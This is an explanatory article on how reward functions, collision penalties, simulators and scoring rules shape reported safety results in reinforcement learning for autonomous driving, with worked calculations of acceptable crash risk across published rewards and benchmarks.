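Rerunning the competing methods would not have taken long. DiLu with o3-mini took about 14 seconds per decision in Zeng and colleagues' test on the four-lane road, so 40 episodes of 30 decisions would take less than five hours. ADRD's code is public, and its rules take less than a millionth of a second per decision.

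## What driving rewards say about crashes

Driving papers often report a collision penalty, but its size means little without the rest of the reward. In 2018, Isele and colleagues trained a simulated car to cross intersections, and in 2019 Chen and colleagues trained one to get through a roundabout in CARLA, a simulator of city streets. Both groups subtracted 10 points for a collision. Isele's car earned 1 point for reaching the far side and lost 0.01 points every fifth of a second, so one crash cancelled at least ten successful crossings. Chen's car could earn 5 points for its speed every tenth of a second, so one crash cancelled about what the car could earn in a fifth of a second.

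In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reconstructed both rewards and estimated the returns they give. A perfect crossing has a return of 0.8, while a roundabout drive that ends in a crash halfway has one of 601.5, so the two returns can't be compared to judge which car drives better.

Even the unit of speed affects how much a crash penalty counts. CIRL, a driving system from 2018, rewards speed in kilometres per hour and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle. A car at 60 km/h earns that much back in a sixth of a second. With speed in metres per second, the same penalty would have been 3.6 times as large relative to the speed reward.

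Two rewards with the same crash penalty can also differ in whether the episode continues after the crash. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the simulator replaces its usual rewards with a single penalty when a crash ends the episode. MetaUrban's page of the same title describes a penalty of 1 for a collision, after which the drive continues. A MetaDrive agent that crashes early loses all the reward it would have earned later, which can be much larger than the penalty.

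### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues looked for every paper on reinforcement learning for driving from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. This gave them 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. They arbitrarily picked 10 as focus papers and tried to establish the full reward of each, usually by writing to the authors. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

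| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers include such hints, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | A drive that people consider worse earns more | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving pays at a crash risk people would reject | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The trained car exploits the reward in an unwanted way | One mild case |
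| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until the agent drove well | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the time step | 9 of 10 |

The first check concerns reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that should help the agent learn, such as staying in the middle of the lane. Shaping can conflict with good driving. One of the 19 papers penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the focus papers used shaping, and none separated it from the true goal or discussed whether it could change which policy is best.

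Designing a reward by trial and error can bias claims that one method is safer than another. If researchers adjust a reward until their own algorithm drives well and then train the baselines on it, the reward suits their algorithm better than the baselines. This is the same imbalance as tuning only the new method, but it is harder to notice because every method appears to face the same task.

Knox and colleagues call the flaws near-universal. That is fair for the papers they studied, although most of the counts are based on only nine or ten rewards, and the checks overlap. The counts also describe research from before 2021.

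### The crash risk at which driving stops paying

In the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards they could analyse gave the crashing car a higher return. One of the seven came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards.

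All seven of those rewards included shaping, and the two that passed did not. The seven probably failed because they also rewarded the car at every step for things like speed or distance, so by halfway it had earned far more than a single penalty could take away. Under all seven, a completed drive still earned at least twice as much as the crash, so an agent that could drive perfectly would do so. The ranking matters when the agent can't be sure of arriving safely and has to decide how much risk to take.

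The third check measures that risk. Suppose a drive ends in a crash with probability q and otherwise succeeds. Its expected return is

(1 − q) × G(success) + q × G(crash)

where G is the return of each outcome. Setting this equal to G(parked) and solving for q gives

q = (G(success) − G(parked)) ÷ (G(success) − G(crash))

The indifference point is the crash probability, q, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Below it, driving has the higher expected return. Knox and colleagues express this point as the probability of success, 1 − q.

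Under Isele's reward, a successful crossing returns 0.8, staying parked returns −1 and a crash returns −10.1. The indifference point, the crash probability at which trying to cross and staying parked have the same expected return, is therefore 1.8 ÷ 10.9, or 16.5 per cent. The table also includes the rewards from Chen, CIRL, the 2017 CARLA publication and LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds.

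| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.42 | 3.8% |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None: even a certain crash pays |
| CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: even a certain crash pays |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None: even a certain crash pays |

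The −2,342 for LeTS-Drive is a correction of the −515.71 that Knox and colleagues print. Their formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure produces the result they report.

They also converted the two indifference points into distances. LeTS-Drive's reward favors driving if the car averages at least 1.02 km per collision, and Isele's favors it if the car averages at least 0.11 km. None of the nine rewards required the car to be safer than a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, would favor driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for that driver.

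The comparison with human drivers is rough, because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and the simulated trips are very short. LeTS-Drive's maps are 40 metres across. If the same 3.8 per cent risk applied to a 1 km trip, there would be one collision about every 26 km, which is still a very poor record. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on how trips are converted to distance.

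The time limit also affects the result. LeTS-Drive's parked car loses 1 point per second, and Knox and colleagues let it sit for the full 120 seconds. With a 60-second limit, it would lose only 60 points, and the indifference point would fall from 3.8 to 1.2 per cent. A designer could cut the acceptable crash risk by two-thirds this way without changing the collision penalty.

### The indifference point in highway-env

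The same calculation works for highway-env's default reward, which subtracts 1 for a crash and adds at most 0.4 for speed and 0.1 for keeping right. *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* gives the agent target speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s, so it can't choose to stop, and the cautious choice is to stay in the right-most lane at 20 m/s. Let's assume that this is always safe, and that the alternative is to drive in the same lane at 30 m/s and risk a crash in the 21st of 40 seconds.

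The first step is the reward for one second, before normalisation:

- Driving at 30 m/s earns 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.
- Driving at 20 m/s earns 0 + 0.1 = 0.1.
- The second with the crash earns −1 + 0.1 = −0.9. highway-env's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* makes a crashed car brake at once, so the calculation leaves out the speed reward.

Next, highway-env normalises the reward, mapping the range from −1 to 0.5 onto the range from 0 to 1:

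normalised reward = (reward + 1) ÷ 1.5

The three values become 1, 0.733 and 0.067. Over 40 seconds, the fast drive returns 40 and the slow one 29.33. The drive with the crash returns 20 for its first 20 seconds and 0.07 for the next, and then nothing, because the crash ends the episode. The slow drive takes the place of the parked car in the formula:

q = (40 − 29.33) ÷ (40 − 20.07) = 10.67 ÷ 19.93 = 53.5 per cent

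Driving fast therefore has the higher expected return unless more than half of the fast drives crash. A crash lowers the return by 19.93 points, of which 19 are reward the car would have earned in the remaining seconds and only 0.67 is the collision penalty.

Doubling the penalty to 2 also changes the normalisation to (reward + 2) ÷ 2.5. The last column of the table shows what happens when the penalty stays at its original value but normalisation is switched off.

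| | Default penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 1, no normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second at 30 m/s | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One second at 20 m/s | 0.733 | 0.84 | 0.1 |
| Second with the crash | 0.067 | 0.04 | −0.9 |
| Return, fast and safe | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Return, slow and safe | 29.33 | 33.6 | 4 |
| Return, fast with a crash | 20.07 | 20.04 | 9.1 |
| Indifference point | 53.5% | 32.1% | None: even a certain crash pays |

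Doubling the penalty lowers the indifference point to 32.1 per cent, mostly because it raises the return of the slow drive from 29.33 to 33.6. The return of the drive with the crash barely changes. Normalisation adds the size of the penalty to the reward for every second before dividing, so a larger penalty works mainly as a larger bonus for staying on the road.

highway-env's *Rewards*, a page of the documentation, justifies normalisation by stating that scaling and shifting rewards doesn't change the best policy. Scaling is harmless, but shifting is harmless only if every episode has the same length, and here a crash makes the episode shorter. Without normalisation, a car that crashes halfway through every drive has a return of 9.1, more than twice that of a car that drives slowly and never crashes. The same page warns that negative rewards can encourage an agent to crash early, which couldn't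 happen if shifting made no difference.

The indifference point of 53.5 per cent depends on when the crash happens. A car that crashes in the first second loses nearly the whole return, and the indifference point falls to 26.7 per cent. Discounting by a factor of 0.99 per second raises it from 53.5 to 59.5 per cent. Real traffic also prevents a car from holding 30 m/s throughout, which makes the risky choice less attractive than in this calculation.

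Toadere's DQN, trained on the default reward, crashed in about a fifth of its episodes, but its average return was higher than the 29.33 a car earns in 40 seconds by never crashing and never exceeding 20 m/s. Some of its crashes may therefore be due to the reward rather than a failure to learn.

A penalty of about 80 would lower the indifference point to 1 per cent. But after normalisation, driving at 30 m/s would earn only 0.005 more per second than driving at 20 m/s, and the agent might never learn to speed up.

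### The terms in use, and what has changed since 2024

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They found no industry standard that a designer could turn into a reward for any of the four. For safety, they cite 12 works that subtract a fixed amount for any collision, so a scrape at low speed gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Other rewards vary the penalty with speed, damage or what the car hit, or penalise near misses and a short time to collision. Progress can mean arriving, covering distance, driving fast or overtaking. Nine of the works leave out comfort.

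A reward also has to combine its terms into one number. The review lists 13 works that add the terms and nine that use weights chosen by hand. It objects that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress, but in practice each term's weight still depends on its units and how often it applies. Isele's and Chen's rewards are both plain sums, yet the same 10-point penalty is decisive in one and almost irrelevant in the other.

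*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward that ranks its goals and penalises risky positions before a crash happens. Its collision penalty is twice as large at the car's top speed as at a standstill. The reward also drops the penalty for running out of time, because a car behind an obstacle may lose more by waiting than by driving into it. Under Chen's reward, for example, a stationary car loses 1 point per second, so after ten seconds it has lost as much as the collision penalty.

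At simulated intersections without traffic lights, the new reward cut collision rates by an average of 21 per cent compared with baseline rewards. The paper also reports more route progress and a higher cumulative reward. Collision rates and route progress mean the same thing for every agent, but cumulative rewards are comparable only if the same formula scores all the agents, and even then the comparison favours agents trained on that formula.

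Rewards from 2025 and 2026 remain just as varied. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and gives 25 for arriving. If only these terms counted and a parked car scored 0, driving would score better on average than staying parked until the probability of hitting a pedestrian reached 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5 per cent. The reward in *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) is the share of progress made, or −1 after a collision. If full progress counts as 1 and a parked car as 0, driving and staying parked score the same at a crash probability of 50 per cent. A crash wipes out all earlier progress, so this reward at least ranks a parked car above a crash. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) similarly replaces the whole reward for a 3.2-second stretch with −5 if the car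 crashes or goes well off the road.

Some recent work randomises the collision penalty. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars in traffic made up of other learning cars and drew each car's collision weight at random between 0 and 1. The penalty is the weight multiplied by 1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s, and a collision ends the drive only if the weight is at least 0.5. At 10 m/s, a car with the highest weight receives a penalty equal to the reward for eight waypoints, while a car with a weight of zero receives no penalty and keeps driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses weights from 0 to 3 and adds the speed term to the weight, so even a car with a weight of zero is penalised. The least careful drivers in the two papers therefore have different incentives, although both papers could be described as training with a randomised collision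 penalty.

At the other extreme, *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no collision penalty and relies entirely on the reward that a car loses when a crash ends the episode. This isn't necessarily more dangerous, since most of what a car loses by crashing in highway-env is already future reward rather than the collision penalty.

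A reward can also be too strict. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a baseline whose reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Its indifference point is zero, so no crash risk is acceptable, but a successful drive earns no more than staying parked, and the trained cars barely moved. A low indifference point is useful only if driving well earns more than staying parked.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of drives matches people's ranking of the same drives. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of drives and −1 if they disagree on every pair. For a crash, a parked car and a successful drive, the 2017 CARLA reward matches the human ranking on two of the three pairs, so its coefficient is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

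LeTS-Drive's reward and Isele's both score 1 on those three drives, even though their indifference points differ. The 2025 version of the measure can distinguish them because it also lets people rank mixtures of outcomes, such as a trip with a 10 per cent chance of a crash. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the measure from checking rewards to tuning and learning them.

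### When shaping does no harm

Designers can reasonably defend shaping. An agent rewarded only on arrival may never arrive by chance, so it needs rewards along the way. A large collision penalty can also teach an agent early in training to avoid crashes by not moving. If researchers judge the trained agent by a separate measure, such as its collision rate, the reward used in training shouldn't matter.

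*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of this argument. It compares two rewards in CARLA. One is the shaped reward from Roach, a popular driving agent, which rewards the car for matching a speed, position and heading chosen by hand-written rules. The other, introduced in the paper, counts only the share of the route completed. Minor violations reduce this reward, and major ones such as collisions end the episode. The paper compares agents trained on each reward by their CARLA driving score, which lowers route completion for each violation, and averages the results over five training seeds.

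| Samples per PPO update | Shaped reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

With small updates, the shaped reward's hints helped, as the defence predicts. With larger ones, the car trained on that reward got stuck standing still on many routes, because it already earned a good reward for being in the right place and facing the right way. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger updates reduce the noise that would otherwise help PPO escape this behaviour. A researcher who had tested only updates of 256 samples would have concluded that shaping was the better choice.

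They also found that some cars trained on the shaped reward learned to wait at green lights. Cars received reward for standing still at a red light, and the lights in CARLA are red most of the time, so a car could get more reward by waiting through the green phase. Its return would have been high, and only the driving score, a separate measure, showed the problem. Measuring the driving score didn't prevent the cars from learning this behavior.

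The simple reward also fails Knox and colleagues' second check, because it scores a crash halfway along the route above staying parked. A full route earns 100 points, and a collision subtracts 1 point and forfeits the points for the rest of the route, so a car that crashes halfway scores about 49 and a parked car scores 0. Yet after training on 300 million samples, the car had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.01, compared with 0.45 for Roach, which had much less training. Failing the check doesn't prove that the trained car will be dangerous, because a capable agent earns the most by finishing without a crash.

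The defence holds when the claim is that one trained car crashes less than another, provided that the separate measure counts crashes directly and applies to every car. Researchers should also choose this measure before training and use it to select settings and training runs. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) meets the main condition in an experiment that trained every method without a collision penalty and compared collisions separately over three seeds. The paper's own method had the fewest extreme collisions, while two rivals navigated as well or better.

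If two learning algorithms each trained on their own reward, a difference in their collision rates doesn't show that one algorithm is safer, because the difference may come from the reward. Even with a shared reward, a high collision rate may mean that the algorithm learned badly or that it learned exactly what the reward encouraged. Knox and colleagues point out that reporting only a measure separate from the return, such as the collision rate, hides which of these happened. Only three of the eight focus papers with reward shaping also reported the return. If a method crashes often, a high return means the reward needs to change, and a low return means the method needs better training.

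Two kinds of shaping are safer because they leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell described the first in 1999. It gives every situation a rating and rewards the agent for the change in rating. A car gains points as it moves towards its goal and loses them if it turns back, so driving in circles earns nothing. The second kind is temporary. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty, which does not discourage an untrained car from moving, and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Under Isele's reward, an indifference point of one crash in 10,000 crossings would require a final penalty of about 18,000 points instead of 10.

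## How simulated traffic and scoring rules shape driving results

The collision rate of a finished driving policy depends partly on the simulator that measures it. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained one policy through self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself. They used Gigaflow, a fast simulator in which the same neural network controls all the road users on a map, up to 150 at a time. They then ran the policy, without retraining it, in simulators that other groups had built. The intervals for Waymax and nuPlan below follow from the number and length of the drives.

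| Test | Other traffic | Driving time | Collisions | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Copies of the same policy | Not given | Not given | 17.5 years, counting off-road incidents too |
| Waymax | Cars that follow fixed rules | 98 hours | 187 | 31 minutes |
| nuPlan | Cars that follow fixed rules | 4.7 hours | 15 | 19 minutes |

The same policy produced all three rows, so the differences come from the traffic, the starting situations and the rules for counting a crash. In the Gigaflow test, the researchers also set every car to drive cautiously and removed the random disturbances they had used in training. They compare the result, over 3 million km between incidents, with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. This comparison is limited because the simulated cars shared the road only with copies of the same policy, while human drivers encounter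 drivers who behave differently from them.

### Four simulators

CARLA simulates towns in three dimensions and scripts dangers for the car, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. MetaDrive assembles random road networks from standard pieces. nuPlan and Waymax show traffic from above and start each drive from a recording of real traffic.

| | CARLA | MetaDrive | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
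| Typical drive | A route of 1 km or more | A random road network | 15 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Vehicle model | Physics engine | Physics engine | Kinematic bicycle model | Simple motion models |
| Other cars | Follow rules and react | Follow rules, or replay recordings | Replay recordings, or follow rules along the lane centre | Replay recordings, or follow rules along the recorded paths |
| Collisions that count | All, including being hit from behind | All that involve the car | Only those that are the car's fault | Any overlap with another road user |
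| Total score | Route completion times penalties | None; papers usually give success rate and cost | Zero after a serious failure, otherwise a weighted average | None |

A kinematic bicycle model treats the car as one steered wheel and one fixed wheel that never slip.

MetaDrive's separate figures fit the approach of safe reinforcement learning. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set a similar driving task, in which a car must reach its landmarks quickly without hitting anything or leaving the road. They plot return and cost separately and aim for zero cost, whereas a single total can let progress make up for a crash.

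### Vehicle models and action spaces

In *CommonRoad-RL* (2021), Wang, Krasowski and Althoff found that changing what the car can physically do can change its collision rate. Their toolbox lets researchers swap one part of a driving task at a time. Wang and colleagues cut 16.5 hours of drone footage of German motorway traffic into 3,000 scenes of 40 seconds. In each scene, they removed one vehicle at random and used PPO to train an agent to drive from that vehicle's starting position to its final one.

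The study compared four agents. The reference agent had continuous controls, a point-mass vehicle and a sparse reward, and each of the other three differed in one of these. The sparse reward gave 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracted 50 for a collision, 20 for leaving the road and 10 for running out of time.

| Change from the reference agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra rewards for progress, safe distance and lane position | Reached the goal much less often, crashed and left the road more often, ran out of time slightly less often |
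| Nine discrete actions instead of continuous controls | Learned more slowly, but similar after 1.5 million steps |
| Kinematic single-track vehicle instead of a point mass | Reached the goal somewhat less often and crashed somewhat more; left the road about equally often |

The reward affected the results most. The researchers suspect that the extra rewards did badly because their weights were untuned, so this result doesn't show that detailed rewards are worse in general. A shorter study would have given a different comparison of the action spaces, since the agent with discrete actions was still behind partway through training.

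The vehicle result is the most relevant to safety claims. A point mass can dodge traffic more easily than a car because it can move in directions that steered wheels don't allow. The kinematic single-track (bicycle) model rules out such moves. Some of the point mass's successful drives may therefore be impossible in a real car. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only one agent per setting and most of the differences are described in words and learning curves.

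Even with the same vehicle, the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking affects the score. Many nuPlan planners output a path, which a standard controller then follows. Jaeger and colleagues ran recorded human paths through two controllers. The human drives lost 1.21 points out of 100 for collisions with nuPlan's standard controller and 0.45 with a more accurate one. When the simulator moved the car directly along the recorded path, they lost 0.22. Most of the collisions with the standard controller were therefore caused by errors in following the path.

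Sisask et al. had a more serious version of this problem when they tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their early agents took sharp curves at speeds that no real tyre could hold, so the researchers limited the available grip. They also varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration commands, without including this information in the policy's inputs. Without that variation, their policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

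### Traffic that replays and traffic that reacts

In replayed traffic, every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements, whatever the tested car does. If that car brakes earlier than the human did, the vehicle behind may drive straight into it. CommonRoad-RL's experiments used this kind of traffic. In reactive traffic, the other cars respond, usually by following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which also controls acceleration in highway-env:

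acceleration = a × (1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (s* ÷ s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s* the desired gap. The car's maximum acceleration on an open road is a, and it brakes when the gap gets too small. The exponent δ determines how early the car reduces its acceleration as it approaches its target speed.

IDM can also drive the tested car, which makes it a simple rule-based baseline. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) built a stronger baseline from IDM, called PDM-Closed. It generates 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates each for four seconds and picks the one with the best score. If the chosen path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

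Jaeger and colleagues ran these rules and several learned planners on the same 1,118 nuPlan scenes in both kinds of traffic. CaRL is their own reinforcement learning agent. In the collision columns, a score of 100 means no collisions that were the car's fault.

| Planner | Type | Total, replayed | Total, reactive | Collisions, replayed | Collisions, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | Human | 93.5 | 80.3 | 98.8 | 85.6 |
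| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.6 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | 97.4 | 97.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 | 95.9 | 93.1 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| IDM | Rules | 75.6 | 77.3 | 88.6 | 89.2 |

The recorded human path scores best in replayed traffic and much lower in reactive traffic. The path is fixed, so it no longer fits around the other cars once they stop following the recording. Its score is therefore not a meaningful upper limit in reactive traffic.

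Two pairs of planners also reverse order between replayed and reactive traffic. PLUTO scores higher than CaRL in replayed traffic but lower in reactive traffic. PlanTF beats IDM by nine points in replayed traffic but trails it by about one in reactive traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic because the surrounding cars use a similar model. The reversal between PlanTF and IDM is consistent with that warning.

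PlanTF and Diffusion Planner both had lower total scores in reactive traffic, but only Diffusion Planner caused more collisions. PlanTF's collision score, where higher is safer, rose by one point, while its route completion fell from 90.7 to 77.2. Rule-driven cars in nuPlan often block the road, so a planner that waits behind them loses points for progress. A lower total therefore doesn't show whether a planner became less safe.

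### Who gets the blame for a crash

Waymax counts every overlap between the tested car and another road user as a collision. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 of their policy's collisions in Waymax. They attributed 55.6 per cent to other cars that moved in ways the policy couldn't avoid, such as swerving into its car. In another 41.7 per cent, the policy's car was already in a collision when the drive began, usually with a pedestrian. They considered the remaining five collisions avoidable and the policy's fault.

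Waymax counted collisions in 0.42 per cent of the policy's 44,097 drives, while the researchers counted them in 0.011 per cent, a rate 37 times lower. The researchers were judging their own policy, but they published videos of every collision. Waymax's count is clearly too high, because it also gives the recorded human drives a collision rate of 0.61 per cent in the same results, and it is unlikely that so many of those drivers really crashed.

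CARLA is stricter than nuPlan in blaming the agent for collisions. In one of CaRL's two main types of failure in CARLA, another car runs a red light and hits CaRL from behind, and CARLA counts this as CaRL's fault. An agent could lower its collision rate by learning to get out of the way, but a rate that includes such crashes doesn't measure how often the agent drives into others.

Simulators also differ in how they score traffic violations. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan's score does not include red-light violations. Sisask et al. inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies in CARLA. They estimate that in 84 per cent of them, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line but before it had fully entered the junction, which CARLA still penalises. In the other 16 per cent, the car used the oncoming lane to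 get around the stop line. In training, that line covered only the car's own lane, so the policy had learned to avoid the penalty without obeying the light.

### How long and how dangerous the drives are

CARLA multiplies its penalties along a route, so longer and busier routes give lower scores to the same driver. Jaeger and colleagues used this to check a published result for Think2Drive, a reinforcement learning planner from 2024. Its paper reported that it handled 84 per cent of dangerous situations and had a driving score of 56.8 on CARLA's "official" test routes. If each failure multiplies the score by 0.65, the average factor per situation is

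0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.65 = 0.944

If the car finishes its route and makes no other mistakes, its expected score is then 100 × 0.944ⁿ for a route with n situations.

| Situations on the route | Expected driving score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94 |
| 5 | 75 |
| 21 | 30 |
| 90 | 0.6 |

CARLA's standard validation routes have about 90 situations each, so Jaeger and colleagues concluded that Think2Drive was probably tested on different routes. Their reimplementation of Think2Drive scored 7 on routes with 5 to 21 situations. The original code is not public, so the low score may partly reflect the reimplementation.

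Benchmarks with similar names can also be different tests. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy scored 92 on a CARLA benchmark called Longest6, and CaRL scored 64 on Longest6 v2. Traffic in v2 moves at up to 80 km/h, two to three times as fast as in the first version, so the 28-point gap doesn't show which policy drives better.

### A careful driver and a quick one

This invented example compares two ways of combining progress with safety. Two drivers each make 100 drives and finish every route. The careful driver never crashes but gets one penalty per drive for going too slowly. The quick driver keeps up with traffic but causes a collision with another vehicle in 20 drives.

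The first formula is the CARLA driving score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, list the penalty factors as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for driving too slowly:

score = route completion × all penalty factors

The second is nuPlan's. A collision that is the car's fault usually sets the score for that drive to zero. Otherwise it is

score = (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) ÷ 16

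Suppose the careful driver makes 70 per cent of the expected progress in nuPlan's fixed time, and both drivers score 100 on every other part of the score.

| | Careful driver | Quick driver | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 100 × 0.70 = 70 | (80 × 100 + 20 × 60) ÷ 100 = 92 | Quick |
| nuPlan | (350 + 500 + 400 + 200) ÷ 16 = 90.6 | (80 × 100 + 20 × 0) ÷ 100 = 80 | Careful |

Under the CARLA formula, the quick driver can crash in up to 75 per cent of its drives before it loses its lead. That is about eight times the limit under nuPlan's formula, which is 9.4 per cent.

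The CARLA result depends heavily on the penalty for slow driving. With a factor of 0.90 instead of 0.70, the quick driver would lose its lead at a crash rate of 25 per cent. In practice, the penalty seems to be milder than 0.70 in some cases. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner for CARLA, averaged 12.5 km/h, while CaRL averaged 16.4. PDM-Lite had 4.5 times as many slow-driving infractions as CaRL and half as many vehicle collisions, and it still scored higher, 73 to 64.

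Researchers can also leave out the slow-driving penalty. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, has its own protocol that reports speed separately and sets a looser time limit. Because speed is reported separately, the careful driver would win there by 100 to 92. On these routes, the planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the CARLA protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's, where another planner, SafeDrive, scored 66.77. A table that mixed the two protocols could therefore put Hydra-NeXt just behind SafeDrive instead of seven points ahead.

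### Open-loop tests

All the tests so far are closed-loop, meaning the car's actions determine where it is a moment later. An open-loop test compares the planner's plan for a recorded situation with what the human driver did, or checks it against safety rules. The car never carries out the plan, so small errors can't build up. Open-loop tests are faster and easier to repeat, but they can give a worse planner a higher score.

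In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that the two kinds of test gave strongly conflicting results in nuPlan. IDM, a model from 2000, scored 77 in reactive closed-loop driving, ahead of three learned planners that scored between 50 and 72. In the open-loop test, IDM scored 38 and the learned planners scored between 64 and 83. When the researchers cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth, its predictions moved closer to the human paths and its open-loop score rose to 48, but it drove worse and its closed-loop score fell to 54.

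Newer open-loop tests predict closed-loop results better than older ones. Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published scores for eight planners on NAVSIM, which checks a four-second plan for collisions, progress and comfort, and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The rank correlation between the two total scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An older open-loop measure, the distance from the human path, had no significant correlation with the closed-loop score across seven planners.

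This is encouraging for overall rankings but is weak evidence about safety. NAVSIM's progress measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the total closed-loop driving score, while its collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so small differences decided their order. The study also compared both measures with the total driving score rather than with closed-loop collisions, so it can't show whether a planner that avoids collisions in NAVSIM also avoids them in CARLA.

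SafeDrive had the best safety figures of the eight planners in NAVSIM and ranked third overall, but it ranked only fifth in Bench2Drive. The paper attributes this to SafeDrive being too cautious and getting penalized for driving slowly. That seems unlikely, because the scores come from the protocol that omits those penalties. Also, two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive in NAVSIM overtook it in the Bench2Drive ranking.

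### What carried over to a second simulator

CaRL is one of the few driving methods with results from both CARLA and nuPlan. According to Jaeger and colleagues, earlier planners had been tested on only one because their code didn't work with the other. They retrained CaRL for nuPlan with one important change to the reward, a bonus for every moment without a serious failure. They added it because a nuPlan drive lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. Without the bonus, the car drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions.

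CaRL had a safety advantage over purely learned planners in both CARLA and nuPlan. In CARLA, its vehicle collision rate was 0.36, compared with 0.43 for PlanT, the best imitation planner tested, and its pedestrian collision rate was 0.01, compared with PlanT's 0.07. In nuPlan, it had a better collision score than Diffusion Planner and PlanTF in both kinds of traffic. CaRL was compared with different planners in each simulator, so these results are evidence about CaRL rather than about any one pair of methods.

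It also did worse on collisions than a rule-based planner in both simulators. PDM-Lite had half its rate of vehicle collisions in CARLA, and PDM-Closed had a better collision score in nuPlan. But both rule-based planners had an advantage. PDM-Lite reads from the simulator which dangerous situation is coming, and PDM-Closed chooses its path with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's score.

Jaeger and colleagues then trained a second version of CaRL with twice as much experience and a reward that copied the weights in nuPlan's score. It beat PDM-Closed by about one point in both kinds of traffic, mainly through progress and comfort. Its collision scores were worse, at 97.2 and 97.1 compared with 98.1 and 97.9 for PDM-Closed. In preliminary tests, the same kind of reward made driving worse in CARLA.

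Gigaflow is a stricter test of transfer because its policy stayed the same across simulators. The table compares it with a strong competing method in each simulator. Lower collision figures are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Rival | Total, Gigaflow v rival | Collisions, Gigaflow v rival |
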